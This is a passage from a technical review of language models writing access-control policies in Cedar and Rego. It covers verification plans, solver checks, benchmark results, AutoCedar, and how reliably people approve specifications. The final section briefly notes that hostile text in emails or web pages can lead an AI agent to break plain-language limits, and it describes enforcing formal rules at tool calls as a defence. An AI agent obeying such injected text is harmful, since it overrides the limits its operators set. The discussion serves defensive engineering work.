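|---|---|---|
| During business hours | All (right) | Approved ones (right) |
| At other times | All (wrong, should be none) | None (right) |

Somebody who tested the policy by trying to pay an invoice from home at night would see the correct refusal. One way to repair the policy is to put everything in a single rule, where `||` means "or":

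```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.isBusinessHours
  && principal.isFinanceManager
  && (resource.invoice.status == "approved" || context.onCorporateNetwork)
};
```

Another is to keep both original rules and add a forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
unless { context.isBusinessHours };
```

Both repaired versions allow the same requests, but forbid rules carry a risk of their own. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Ignoring a permit rule can only reduce access, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow requests that the rule was meant to block. Cedar's validator is partly meant to catch such errors before anyone uses the policy.

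### Ceilings, floors and liveness checks

Zhou and colleagues judge each policy by a verification plan. Each check in the plan has a small reference policy and covers a group of requests, such as all requests to issue a payment. Let P be the set of requests that the generated policy permits, R the set that the reference policy permits, and D the set that the check covers.

| Check | Formula | Meaning |
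|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | P ∩ D ⊆ R | Within D, the policy allows nothing that the reference denies |
| Floor | R ∩ D ⊆ P | Within D, the policy allows everything that the reference allows |
| Liveness | P ∩ R ∩ D ≠ ∅ | The policy allows at least one request in D that the reference allows |

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, ⊆ means "lies within", and ∅ is the empty set. Ceilings catch errors that add access, and floors catch errors that remove it. A policy that denies everything passes every ceiling, so a plan with only ceilings would accept it. A liveness check rules out such a policy without specifying which requests must be allowed.

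The plan for the payments example has five checks. The two-rule policy passes four of them.

| Type | What the check requires | Two-rule policy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | In business hours and off the network, finance managers can pay approved invoices | Passes |
| Floor | In business hours and on the network, finance managers can pay any invoice | Passes |
| Ceiling | Only finance managers can pay, and off the network only approved invoices | Passes |
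| Ceiling | Nobody can pay outside business hours | Fails |
| Liveness | At least one legitimate payment is possible | Passes |

To decide a ceiling check, an SMT solver searches for a request that breaks it, meaning one that lies in P and D but not in R. Let m mean that the person is a finance manager, h that it is business hours, n that the request comes from the corporate network, and a that the invoice is approved. For the business-hours ceiling, the solver has to make this formula true:

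[(h ∧ m ∧ a) ∨ (n ∧ m)] ∧ ¬h

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The part before ∨ needs h to be true, which contradicts ¬h. The part after ∨ works if m and n are true and h is false. Software turns these values into a counterexample, in which a finance manager called "P0" issues a payment from the corporate network outside business hours.

For the single-rule version, the formula becomes h ∧ m ∧ (a ∨ n) ∧ ¬h. No values can make it true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that no request breaks the ceiling. For a floor, the solver searches for a request in R and D but not in P. If a liveness check fails, the policy allows none of the requests in question, so no single request can serve as a counterexample.

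The solver's answer can also include things that can't exist in Cedar. In an example from Torlak, a category of courses is its own ancestor. Amazon's software repairs these errors before it presents the counterexample. A computer-checked proof, which assumes the solver is correct, shows that the repaired request is still a counterexample.

### The test on 375 requirements

The requirements come from CedarInstruct, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues built for training and testing. It has 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains, such as invoice approval. For each scenario, a program starts from a handwritten outline of the domain, picks an action and combines rules for it. One type of rule is separation of duty, which prevents the person who created an invoice from also approving it. GPT-5.5 then writes the rules as an English requirement, and the automated system AutoCedar produces the schema, the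 verification plan and a policy that passes the plan. Plans average between seven and eight checks.

Each tested model received a requirement and a schema, but not the plan, and wrote one policy. A policy counts as correct if it is valid and passes every check.

| Model | Valid | Correct | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.87% | 33.60% | 71.10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.00% | 30.67% | 73.12% |
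| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.07% | 2.67% | 23.51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verified policies | 99.20% | 42.93% | 78.93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with further training (RAISE-OC) | 99.20% | 46.93% | 80.78% |

GPT-6 Astra failed on 249 requirements, and Cedar's validator rejected only 8 of the policies it wrote for them, or about 3 per cent. That is close to the share of visible errors reported among GPT-4o's wrong SQL queries. By the plans' standard, the other 241 policies were silent errors, as were all 260 of Claude's failures.

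Most of the errors gave people too much access, which users don't complain about. GPT-6 Astra's policies failed 35.7 per cent of the checks for excess permission and 20.3 per cent of those for excess restriction. Claude's failed 39.6 and 12.4 per cent.

The share of checks passed overstates how good the policies are. The two-rule payments policy passes 80 per cent of its checks but still lets a manager pay an unapproved invoice at night.

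### How much depends on the plan

The solver can't verify that a check matches what the requirement means. In the payments example, the exception for the corporate network could be read as lifting both the business-hours and approval conditions, in which case the two-rule policy is correct.

Zhou and colleagues reworded this requirement for publication to state every case explicitly. The version in the dataset was presumably less clear, and other requirements may have been too. People and a language model checked whether the plans matched the text, but only for samples of the scenarios.

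GPT-5.5's result suggests that scores depend partly on how the plans interpret the requirements. It is older than GPT-6 Astra and wrote valid policies for only 82.93 per cent of the requirements, yet it wrote correct ones for 38.13 per cent. Among valid policies alone, 46 per cent were correct, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 31 per cent for Claude. GPT-5.5 had written the requirements and worked on the plans as part of AutoCedar, so it may have had an advantage on ambiguous sentences. Zhou and colleagues exclude it from their comparisons because of this role.

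The scenarios are also simpler than real policies in some ways. About 86 per cent of them govern a single action. Time and network conditions appear as ready-made yes-or-no values, so the models never had to compare dates or IP addresses. The dataset leaves out rules that need totals across many records, and rules that depend on a person's earlier actions unless the application already records those actions.

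The success rate of about one in three therefore measures how often a model's first attempt matches one exact reading of a synthetic requirement. Some of the policies counted as failures may reflect reasonable interpretations, though they are still silent errors if the company meant something else.

### Training on verified policies

Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model with 9 billion parameters. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of its Cedar policies were valid with the short prompt that the frontier models received, and the 45 per cent in the table required a longer prompt that explained the syntax. Zhou and colleagues then trained it on 4,386 requirements paired with policies that had passed their plans. After training, almost all of its policies were valid and 42.93 per cent were correct, a higher share than either frontier model achieved. Another round of training on the same examples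 brought no improvement.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and learns from its score. It writes eight policies for a requirement, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training method compares the policies within this group:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

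Training makes policies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight policies in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 39 per cent of the groups, and training raised the score by only half a percentage point.

The method RAISE-OC gives the model hints when all eight attempts fail. It selects the checks that the attempts failed most often, up to four. The model then writes eight new policies, and the prompt for each describes one of these checks and, where possible, includes a counterexample. Because users' prompts won't contain such hints, training gives less weight to text that the model would have been unlikely to write without them. RAISE-OC raised the score to 46.93 per cent, or 15 more correct policies out of 375. Four other ways of using the verifier's results changed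 the score by less than one point. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that the small model costs about a hundredth of a cent per policy to run, compared with 6 cents for GPT-6 Astra and 14 cents for Claude, although the frontier models' figures include overhead from the companies' coding tools.

The trained model's lead over the frontier models may not carry over to other requirements, because the test scenarios come from the same 44 domains and the same automated process as the training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that trained models may have partly learned how that process interprets ambiguous text. They also tested the model, but not the frontier models, on CedarBench, a separate set of 221 tasks from the AutoCedar project. There, 43 per cent of its policies were correct and a third were invalid,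 so its errors were more often visible.

Another experiment used an imaginary organisation with one schema and six actions, such as editing and approving documents. The model trained on the general dataset solved 7.81 per cent of 256 test cases. After further training on 1,024 cases from the same organisation, it solved 94.92 per cent, although the test cases combined the rules in new ways. A company whose schema rarely changes might get reliable results from a small model if it can produce about a thousand verified examples. But such a large improvement could also mean that the model learned how recurring phrases are interpreted in the plans.

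### Naming the failed checks

A model can also use the verifier's results to repair a policy. Zhou and colleagues gave their trained models a description of each failed check, with a counterexample if the solver had produced one, and asked for a new version. In a separate test for comparison, they told the models only that the policy had failed.

| Model | First attempt | One repair | Two repairs | Told only that it failed |
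|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, verified policies only | 42.93% | 64.00% | 67.73% | 45.33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RAISE-OC | 46.93% | 66.93% | 70.40% | 50.40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verified policies only | 46.40% | 73.60% | 76.80% | 50.40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISE-OC | 48.00% | 74.40% | 78.93% | 52.27% |

In the first row, telling the model which checks failed produced 79 more correct policies, while a plain second attempt produced 9 more. The content of the feedback matters more than the extra attempt.

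Repair was much less effective for SQL, where GPT-4o had to guess which queries were wrong and broke many correct ones. With Cedar, the solver flags only policies that fail the plan, so those that pass need no rewriting.

The descriptions also supply details that the original requirement may have left unclear. For the two-rule payments policy, the feedback states that a finance manager must not be able to issue payments outside business hours, which settles how far the network exception goes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the intended meaning, and the rest from correcting faulty logic. Either way, someone needs a reliable plan before the model can receive such feedback. The experiment didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so it doesn't show how much they would gain.

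### Why other studies report different rates

The highest published error rates come from a task that requires little interpretation. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models rebuild about 580 policies in the language that Amazon's cloud customers use. Each model described an existing policy in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it, then wrote a policy from that description in a new conversation. A solver compared the result with the original.

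The best reasoning model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy in 93.7 per cent of cases, and the best model without a reasoning step did so in 45.8 per cent. These are the top results in each group, although the paper's abstract presents them as if they described each group as a whole. Most of the reasoning models scored between 86.4 and 93.7 per cent, but Claude scored far lower, and the lowest result was 36.0 per cent. The models without a reasoning step ranged from 15.4 to 45.8 per cent.

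A model may not need to understand a policy well to rebuild it, because a thorough description can list every action, resource and condition. Vatsa and colleagues also gave the models 20 sample requests for each policy, half of which the policy allowed, and asked whether it would allow each one. The reasoning models answered 59.1 to 67.9 per cent correctly, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

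Vague descriptions make the task harder. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 recreate 47 Amazon policies from a software engineer's descriptions. When the descriptions were in loose English, most of the new policies allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied some that the originals allowed. When the engineer used a fixed format, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, the policies were more precise in most cases.

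#### Policies in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used tool for enforcing rules in cloud software. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, compared two ways of having Claude translate 372 access statements into Rego. One used a single prompt. The other used a system that first identified the person, action, resource and conditions, checked them against a list of permitted terms, and sent any compiler errors back to Claude. The system succeeded on 50.3 per cent of the statements and the single prompt on 15.3 per cent.

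Most of this gap comes from statements for which one method produced no policy. The single prompt yielded Rego for 77 of the 372 statements, and 74.0 per cent of those policies passed every test. The system passed on 90.9 per cent of the same 77 statements. It rejected 166 statements because it couldn't identify a person, action or resource. These rejections make up most of its failures, and a user would notice them because no policy came back.

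A compile rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. The earlier *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reported a rate of 95.3 per cent, counting only the statements that the system had accepted. In the newer study, 54.0 per cent of all 372 policies compiled, or about 98 per cent of those accepted.

The test for correctness is also weaker here than in the Cedar study. A Rego policy has to compile, pass a style check and give the right answer on a few generated test requests, but no solver compares it with a reference. The software also takes the conditions from the finished rule and adds any missing values they need to the test request that the rule should allow, so a rule with an extra condition that nobody asked for could pass.

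Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe several silent errors in the policies from the single prompt. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" may let in every nurse. Only three of the eight statements that prohibited something produced a working deny rule. The others could leave the action denied by default but not explicitly prohibited, so another rule could still allow it.

#### Counting requests instead of policies

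In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write policies for 228 public software projects. The models worked from each project's code, comments and documentation, but did not see its existing policy. After repairs based on the validators' error messages, 99 to 100 per cent of the policies were valid. By comparison, 40.6 to 55.7 per cent of the developers' own policies failed validation, depending on the language.

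Two other models then wrote test requests and worked out from the same material whether a policy should allow them. The generated Cedar policies gave the expected answer to between 82.0 and 86.5 per cent of these requests. When a policy's answer differed from the expected one, a model rechecked the test and could change the expected answer, which may have raised the rate. Human reviewers judged 91.5 to 96.9 per cent of a sample of 390 tests correct.

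On 12 Cedar projects, the model's policies gave the expected answer 91.9 per cent of the time when it had all the material, but only 57.9 per cent when it had just the documentation. Developers had recorded some of their intent only in the code and comments, so a model given only a written requirement may be unable to get the policy right.

| Study | What the model works from | What counts as success | Success rate |
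|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | An English requirement and a schema | Passing every check in a plan | 31–34% (frontier models) |
| Vatsa and colleagues, AutoCedar baseline | English requirements | Equivalence to a reference policy | 66% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Amazon policies | Its own detailed description of a policy | Equivalence to the original | 15–94% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | A short English statement | Compiling and passing generated tests | 15% or 50% |
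| Mostofa and colleagues, Cedar projects | Code, comments and documentation | Expected answer to each test request | 82–87% |

The rates in the last column measure different things. A model that rebuilds a policy from its own description already has the intended meaning in detail, while a model that starts from a requirement has to work it out. The 66 per cent in the AutoCedar test came from direct generation on 200 cases. The requirements and set-up differed from those in the test of the frontier models, so comparing the results doesn't show that one model is better than another.

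Counting individual requests also gives a much higher score than counting whole policies. The Cedar projects had about 23 test requests each, so a policy that gave 86.5 per cent of the expected answers would still differ on about three requests. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, one wrongly allowed request makes the whole policy incorrect.

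## AutoCedar and the approval of intent before a policy is written

A solver can compare a Cedar policy with a verification plan in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to write the plan. AutoCedar, the system that produced the plans in the previous section, has a language model draft the plan in small pieces and submits each piece for approval before any policy exists. The model can then rewrite the policy as often as necessary but can't change the plan.

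In a test on 200 requirements, Vatsa and colleagues found that 178 of AutoCedar's policies had exactly the same meaning as an independent reference policy, compared with 132 when a model wrote the policies directly. Of AutoCedar's other 22 runs, three ended without a finished policy and 19 produced wrong policies that passed every check.

### Building the plan

Vatsa and colleagues explain the method using the example of an album-sharing application. The requirements, code and messages below are a simplified, constructed version of that example.

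1. Members of a band may listen to and download its albums.
2. Guests whom the band has invited to an album may listen to it.
3. Guests may also download the album if the band has turned downloads on.
4. While an album is under embargo, nobody outside the band may listen to it or download it.

AutoCedar starts with the schema. A model might propose this one:

```
entity Band;
entity User in [Band];
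entity Album {
  band: Band,
  guests: Set<User>,
  downloadsOn: Bool,
  underEmbargo: Bool
};
action listen, download appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Album]
};
```

The second line lets a user belong to one or more bands, and each album records which band it belongs to. The schema alone doesn't allow any request.

The next step is a map of which sentences govern which requests.

| Sentence | Listening | Downloading |
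|---|---|---|
| 1. Band members | allows | allows |
| 2. Invited guests | allows | – |
| 3. Guests, downloads on | – | allows |
| 4. Embargo | restricts | restricts |

The map shows that the embargo limits what sentences 2 and 3 grant. The two-rule payments policy in the previous section omitted such a limit.

The model then writes one small condition for each sentence. The paper calls these pieces "atoms".

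| Sentence | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | allows | `principal in resource.band` |
| 2 | allows | `resource.guests.contains(principal)` |
| 3 | allows | `resource.guests.contains(principal) && resource.downloadsOn` |
| 4 | blocks | `resource.underEmbargo && !(principal in resource.band)` |

Software checks that each condition fits the schema. If a condition needs something the schema lacks, such as a field for the embargo, AutoCedar repairs the schema and repeats the checks.

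A person or another model then approves or rejects each condition. The reviewer sees the original sentence and a plain-English version of the condition, and doesn't have to judge a whole policy at once. If two possible conditions would treat some request differently, AutoCedar can show the reviewer that request, and the reviewer decides whether the policy should allow it. This resembles the clarifying questions for SQL, except that the reviewer's answer becomes a permanent part of the plan.

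The reviewer approves the English version, but the solver later enforces the Cedar version. If the two differ, a reviewer who reads only the English could approve a correct statement while the plan contains an incorrect one.

Once all the conditions are approved, a program calculates the floors and ceilings, which are the least and the most that the policy may allow. For downloads, let b mean that the user is in the album's band, g that the user is an invited guest, d that downloads are turned on, and e that the album is under embargo.

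| Check | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | b | Band members can always download |
| Floor | g ∧ d ∧ ¬e | Guests can download if downloads are on and there is no embargo |
| Ceiling | b ∨ (g ∧ d) | Nobody else can download |
| Ceiling | ¬e ∨ b | Under embargo, only band members can download |

Here the floors and ceilings leave no gap, so every policy that passes has the same meaning. If the requirements left a case open, a policy could pass whether it allowed or denied that case.

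Floors and ceilings can also contradict each other. If sentence 4 said that *nobody* may download an album under embargo, the floor for band members would require downloads that the ceiling forbids, and no policy could satisfy both. AutoCedar checks for such conflicts before requesting a policy and reports them to the reviewer, who must decide which sentence takes priority.

### Writing and repairing the policy

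The model can now write the policy. Its first attempt at the rules for downloads might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
when { principal in resource.band };

permit (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
when {
  resource.guests.contains(principal)
  && resource.downloadsOn
};
```

Both rules follow their sentences closely, but neither mentions the embargo. To test the embargo ceiling, the solver looks for values that make this formula true:

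[b ∨ (g ∧ d)] ∧ e ∧ ¬b

It is true when g, d and e are true and b is false. The counterexample is therefore an invited guest who downloads an album under embargo. AutoCedar turns this result into a repair message, which could read:

```
FAILED CHECK: embargo ceiling
DIRECTION: tighten
The policy allows a request that it must deny:
  user:   Guest0, not in the album's band
  action: download
  album:  Album0, under embargo, downloads on, Guest0 invited
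Remove this access without removing any required access.
```

The direction matters because the same request could appear in a message about a missing permission, which would need the opposite repair. AutoCedar takes the direction from the type of check. A failed ceiling means "tighten", a failed floor means "loosen", and a failed liveness check means the policy must allow at least one request of a certain kind. If a policy is invalid, the message points to the faulty expression.

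Suppose the model responds by forbidding all downloads of albums under embargo. That stops the guest, but it also stops the band, so the band's floor fails and the model is then prompted to loosen the policy. AutoCedar keeps a record of earlier attempts and can warn the model when the model is alternating between two errors. With `&& !resource.underEmbargo` added to the second rule, the policy passes all four checks.

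The messages can't change the plan or add a new requirement to it. If P is the set of requests that the finished policy allows, L is everything the floors require and U is everything that all the ceilings permit, then the solver has proved that

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

and that each liveness check has at least one allowed request. Vatsa and colleagues are explicit that this guarantee covers the organisation's real intention only if the approved plan captures it.

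### The wrong kind of band member

The solver can't make up for a distinction that is missing from the schema. Suppose the model had stored "band member" as a role:

```
entity User {
  role: String
};
```

The condition for sentence 1 would become `principal.role == "bandMember"`. The role doesn't record which band a person belongs to, so a drummer in one band could download another band's unreleased album. In English, the condition still reads "band members may download albums", which sounds right.

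No later check can catch this error. The solver searches all the requests the schema can describe, and in this schema the album's own drummer and a drummer from another band look the same. A floor or ceiling can't treat them differently, so the solver can't produce a counterexample. AutoCedar's schema repair doesn't help either, because it starts when a condition needs a missing field, and this condition has the field it needs.

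The reviewer would have to notice the problem while approving the schema. This is harder than approving a condition because the schema doesn't state who may do what. The reviewer has to think of two people whom the application should treat differently and check whether the schema includes the information needed to distinguish them.

### All 221 CedarBench tasks

CedarBench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 79 tasks based on variations of Cedar's official example applications, such as a hotel chain and a document-sharing service, and 142 handwritten tasks on topics such as delegated and emergency access. Each task includes an English specification, a schema and a finished verification plan.

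AutoCedar solved all 221 tasks with each of two models. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models the specification and schema and asked for a policy directly, allowing up to three attempts to produce a valid one.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: valid policies | 204 | 148 |
| Direct: policies that passed the whole plan | 176 | 3 |
| AutoCedar: policies that passed the whole plan | 221 | 221 |
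| AutoCedar: average attempts per task | 1.67 | 2.51 |
| AutoCedar: average model cost per task | 4.1 cents | 1.9 cents |

Haiku, a small, cheap model, wrote 148 valid policies, and 145 of them were silent errors by the plans' standard. With feedback from the solver, it needed only about one more attempt per task than GPT-5.5 and cost less than half as much. The cost excludes the solver's work and the time a person would spend on approval.

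The perfect score shows that the models can find a policy that satisfies a given plan within 20 attempts. It doesn't measure whether the plans are right, because success was defined as satisfying the plan, and AutoCedar keeps trying until a policy does so or the attempts run out.

#### Which part of the feedback helps

Vatsa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on 100 of the tasks with different amounts of information.

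| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| The same with the approved conditions, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
| The solver's own output, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| AutoCedar's repair messages, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 | $5.83 |

Showing GPT-5.5 the approved conditions didn't help it solve more tasks, but the policies that failed had far fewer violations. Some of that drop may come from how the researchers counted violations. The 15 failures in the first row average about 104 violations each, far more than the number of checks in a typical plan, so the count probably includes a large penalty for invalid policies.

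The plan can help a weaker model more. The small model that Zhou and colleagues trained solved 7.81 per cent of the cases from an unfamiliar organisation without the plan and 58.20 per cent with it.

Most of the remaining gain for GPT-5.5 came from letting it try again with the solver's output. The difference from adding repair messages was small, but with them GPT-5.5 solved the last six tasks, for which the solver's output had not been enough, at almost no extra cost.

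### Tests that don't rely on the plan

To check whether the plans themselves are right, researchers need a separate source for the intended meaning. One test used the requirements for iTrust, a medical records system; CyberChair, an academic conference management system; and an IBM course registration system. The researchers wrote 182 access requests whose correct answers followed from those requirements. AutoCedar's policies answered all of them correctly.

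GPT-5.5 didn't produce a valid policy for any of the three systems, even with AutoCedar's schema. The researchers corrected small syntax errors in two of its policies and tested those.

| System | GPT-5.5: checks passed | GPT-5.5: requests correct | AutoCedar: requests correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 20 of 21 | 72 of 76 | 76 of 76 |
| CyberChair | 8 of 20 | 58 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
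| iTrust | – | – | 38 of 38 |

The wrong answers involved the same rules as the failed checks, which suggests that a failed check usually points to a real error. Passing every check is weaker evidence that a policy is correct, because the researchers built both the plans and the test requests from the same text, and a misreading could have affected both. Mostofa and colleagues give the same warning about their own tests, which come from the same project files as the policies.

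The comparison with 200 independent references avoids this problem. A further test used 316 individual requests, some of which can't be tested on a particular policy because its schema can't describe them.

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference | 178 of 200 (89%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| Requests that could be expressed | 270 of 316 (85%) | 253 of 316 (80%) |
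| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 (99%) | 109 of 253 (43%) |

The 99 per cent figure leaves out 46 requests, or about one in seven. If they all counted as failures, AutoCedar would score 85 per cent and direct generation 34 per cent. That may be too harsh, since two sensible designs for an application can describe the same situation differently. But a schema can also be unable to express a request because it lacks a distinction, like the one between members of different bands, and leaving that request out of the score hides the error.

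The reference requirements were also unusually explicit, which probably explains some of the gap between the 66 per cent for direct generation here and the success rate of about one-third for frontier models in the previous section. Explicit text also makes the plan easier to write, so AutoCedar would probably score below 89 per cent on ordinary requirements, which often don't mention every case.

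### Nineteen wrong policies that passed every check

The 200 runs ended in three ways:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The policy passed every check and matched the reference | 178 |
| The policy passed every check but differed from the reference | 19 |
| The run didn't finish | 3 |

A user would notice an unfinished run because there would be no policy to install. The other 19 failures were silent, and they made up 9.6 per cent of the 197 policies that passed.

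In all 19 cases the plan was wrong. Sixteen plans had a faulty floor, two had a faulty ceiling and one had both. The solver's results were correct, since the policies did satisfy the plans. Verification had removed the errors a model makes when it translates a settled meaning into Cedar, leaving only errors in the specification.

In the 17 cases with a faulty floor, the plan required access that the reference denies. In the album example, a similar mistake would be to overlook sentence 4 when calculating the floor for guests:

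| | Floor for guests | An invited guest downloads an album under embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan | g ∧ d ∧ ¬e | Policy must deny it |
| Wrong plan | g ∧ d | Policy must allow it |

(The embargo ceiling would conflict with this wrong floor, so AutoCedar would notice the mistake unless the plan had lost the ceiling as well.)

A wrong floor can let an error through, and it also causes the solver to reject correct policies. If the model wrote the right policy on its first attempt, the solver would reject it for denying the guest and return a repair message calling for a looser rule. The model could finish only by adding access that nobody wanted. False alarms did similar damage in the SQL experiments, but this one is more convincing because it comes with a concrete counterexample and a proof.

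A guest who can download an album early has no reason to report it. An administrator also has less reason to check a policy after seeing that it passed formal verification than after learning that a model wrote it in a single attempt.

The 19 errors also affect how far to trust the scores in the previous section, because Zhou and colleagues used AutoCedar to build their dataset. If 9.6 per cent of the plans for their 375 test requirements were wrong, about 36 plans would be faulty, which could explain only a small part of GPT-6 Astra's failures on 249 requirements. The rate could be higher for this dataset if its requirements were less explicit. In training, a faulty plan would also reward policies with the same mistake.

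### Can a model approve the plan?

The evaluation of AutoCedar didn't test approval by people, although the approval step is the only one at which anybody compares the plan with what the organisation wants. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning requests into checkable specifications, describes the general difficulty as having "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is an independent source of right answers.

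A model can stand in for the user, but it has only the written requirement. It can detect a condition that contradicts the text, but it may resolve an ambiguity in the text the same way as the model that wrote the condition.

Even when the text is clear, models make mistakes in this kind of comparison. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement. Some of the pairs use Dafny, a programming language in which a "contract" states what a piece of code must do. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the contract describes removing the last. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs pass Dafny's verification, just as the 19 wrong Cedar policies passed theirs.

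The researchers first showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 both texts and asked whether the texts agreed. On the Dafny pairs, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the faithful contracts as mismatches and missed a quarter of the mismatches the researchers had created by changing the English requirement.

Claimcheck, their own method, is a round-trip check in which one model translates and another compares. On Dafny, it reduced the false acceptance rate to 5.5 per cent and the false rejection rate to 8.3 per cent. The results were worse when the second model also saw the formal statement, possibly because a model tends to read a statement as meaning what it expects, which is the reason Amster and colleagues give for separating the two steps.

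These error rates are far lower than those of Google's round-trip check for SQL, which accepted 65.8 per cent of wrong queries. But the Dafny contracts come from short textbook programs, and the researchers introduced the mismatches deliberately. The mistakes a model makes by itself may be harder to spot.

AutoCedar's small conditions are closer in size to these contracts than a complete policy would be, which should make them easier to approve, but a plan needs many approvals. If a reviewer wrongly objected to 8.3 per cent of correct statements, and the mistakes were independent, there would be a 45 per cent chance of at least one false objection in a plan with seven correct statements. Each false objection takes time and could lead the model to replace a correct condition with a wrong one.

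### Can a person approve it?

A person can know things that the requirement doesn't mention, such as that guests have leaked albums before. That doesn't mean they will notice errors in formal statements, and the results of the closest available experiment are discouraging.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications that limited how the blue team could move in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether each specification guaranteed a win for blue, allowed blue to lose, or could not be satisfied. They answered correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

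Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed blue to lose. They approved or misclassified the latter more often than they identified them correctly. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In an approval step, it would lead reviewers to approve the statements they are supposed to stop. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

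Replacing the logical symbols with English words made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident.

The task was considerably harder than approving an AutoCedar condition like "Invited guests may download an album if the band has turned downloads on." The specifications described sequences of moves over time, and participants had to work out every way a game could unfold. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a plain-English version is enough for a reviewer to notice a mistake.

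Vatsa and colleagues ran a study with 14 people. Each participant saw a requirement, an access request and excerpts from two Cedar policies, one from AutoCedar and one from direct generation, without knowing which was which. They then judged which policy handled the request better.

| Scenario | AutoCedar preferred | Direct generation, a tie or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 52 of 56 answers | 4 |
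| Student grades | 30 of 42 answers | 12 |
| **Total** | **82 of 98 answers** | **16** |

Participants liked policies that stated their limits explicitly and criticised broad permissions. But AutoCedar's policy could be better than the other policy and still be wrong. The participants also didn't approve any part of a plan.

A direct test would give reviewers both correct and incorrect conditions, including the faulty floors from the 19 failed policies, and count how many of each they accept. It would also need schemas in which "band member" is a role, since a reviewer who approves only the conditions could not catch that mistake.

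## Turning instructions for AI agents into enforced rules

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions such as "refund this order" or "change this booking". People usually set its limits in plain language, for example "never refund more than $500". The model may misread such an instruction, and hostile text in an email or web page can lead it to break the limit. A company can instead translate the instruction into a formal rule that separate software enforces, but this translation can also contain silent errors.

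### Cedar rules at each tool call

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a May 2026 post by Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan, describes how Amazon does this. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and refuses every call that no Cedar rule permits. Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or in English. For English, the process has five steps:

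1. A language model translates the English into Cedar rules.
2. Software builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the tools.
3. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema.
4. Cedar Analysis, which uses a solver, looks for faulty logic in each rule, and the results guide corrections.
5. When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set and rejects it if it finds an error.

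| Check | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|
| Validation | A rule names a tool or parameter that doesn't exist |
| Rule that never applies | The customer must be "Gold" and "Platinum" at once |
| Rule that always applies | The order must be for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 |
| Conflict between rules | One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids all their refunds under $500 |

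All of these are faults no matter what the administrator intended, so the software can find them without knowing that intention. The two-rule payments policy would pass all four checks, even though it lets a manager pay an unapproved invoice at night. The names it uses exist, each rule permits some payments but not all, and the rules don't conflict.

One of AWS's own examples shows how small such a difference can be. This is a simplified version:

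```
permit (principal, action == Action::"applyDiscount", resource)
when {
  principal.tier == "Platinum" && context.input.quantity >= 50
}
unless {
  context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"])
};
```

The English instruction is that platinum customers get a discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Suppose a platinum customer orders 60 ordinary chairs and one limited-edition lamp. Under the formal rule, the whole order gets no discount because it contains a limited-edition product. The company may have meant to exclude only the lamp.

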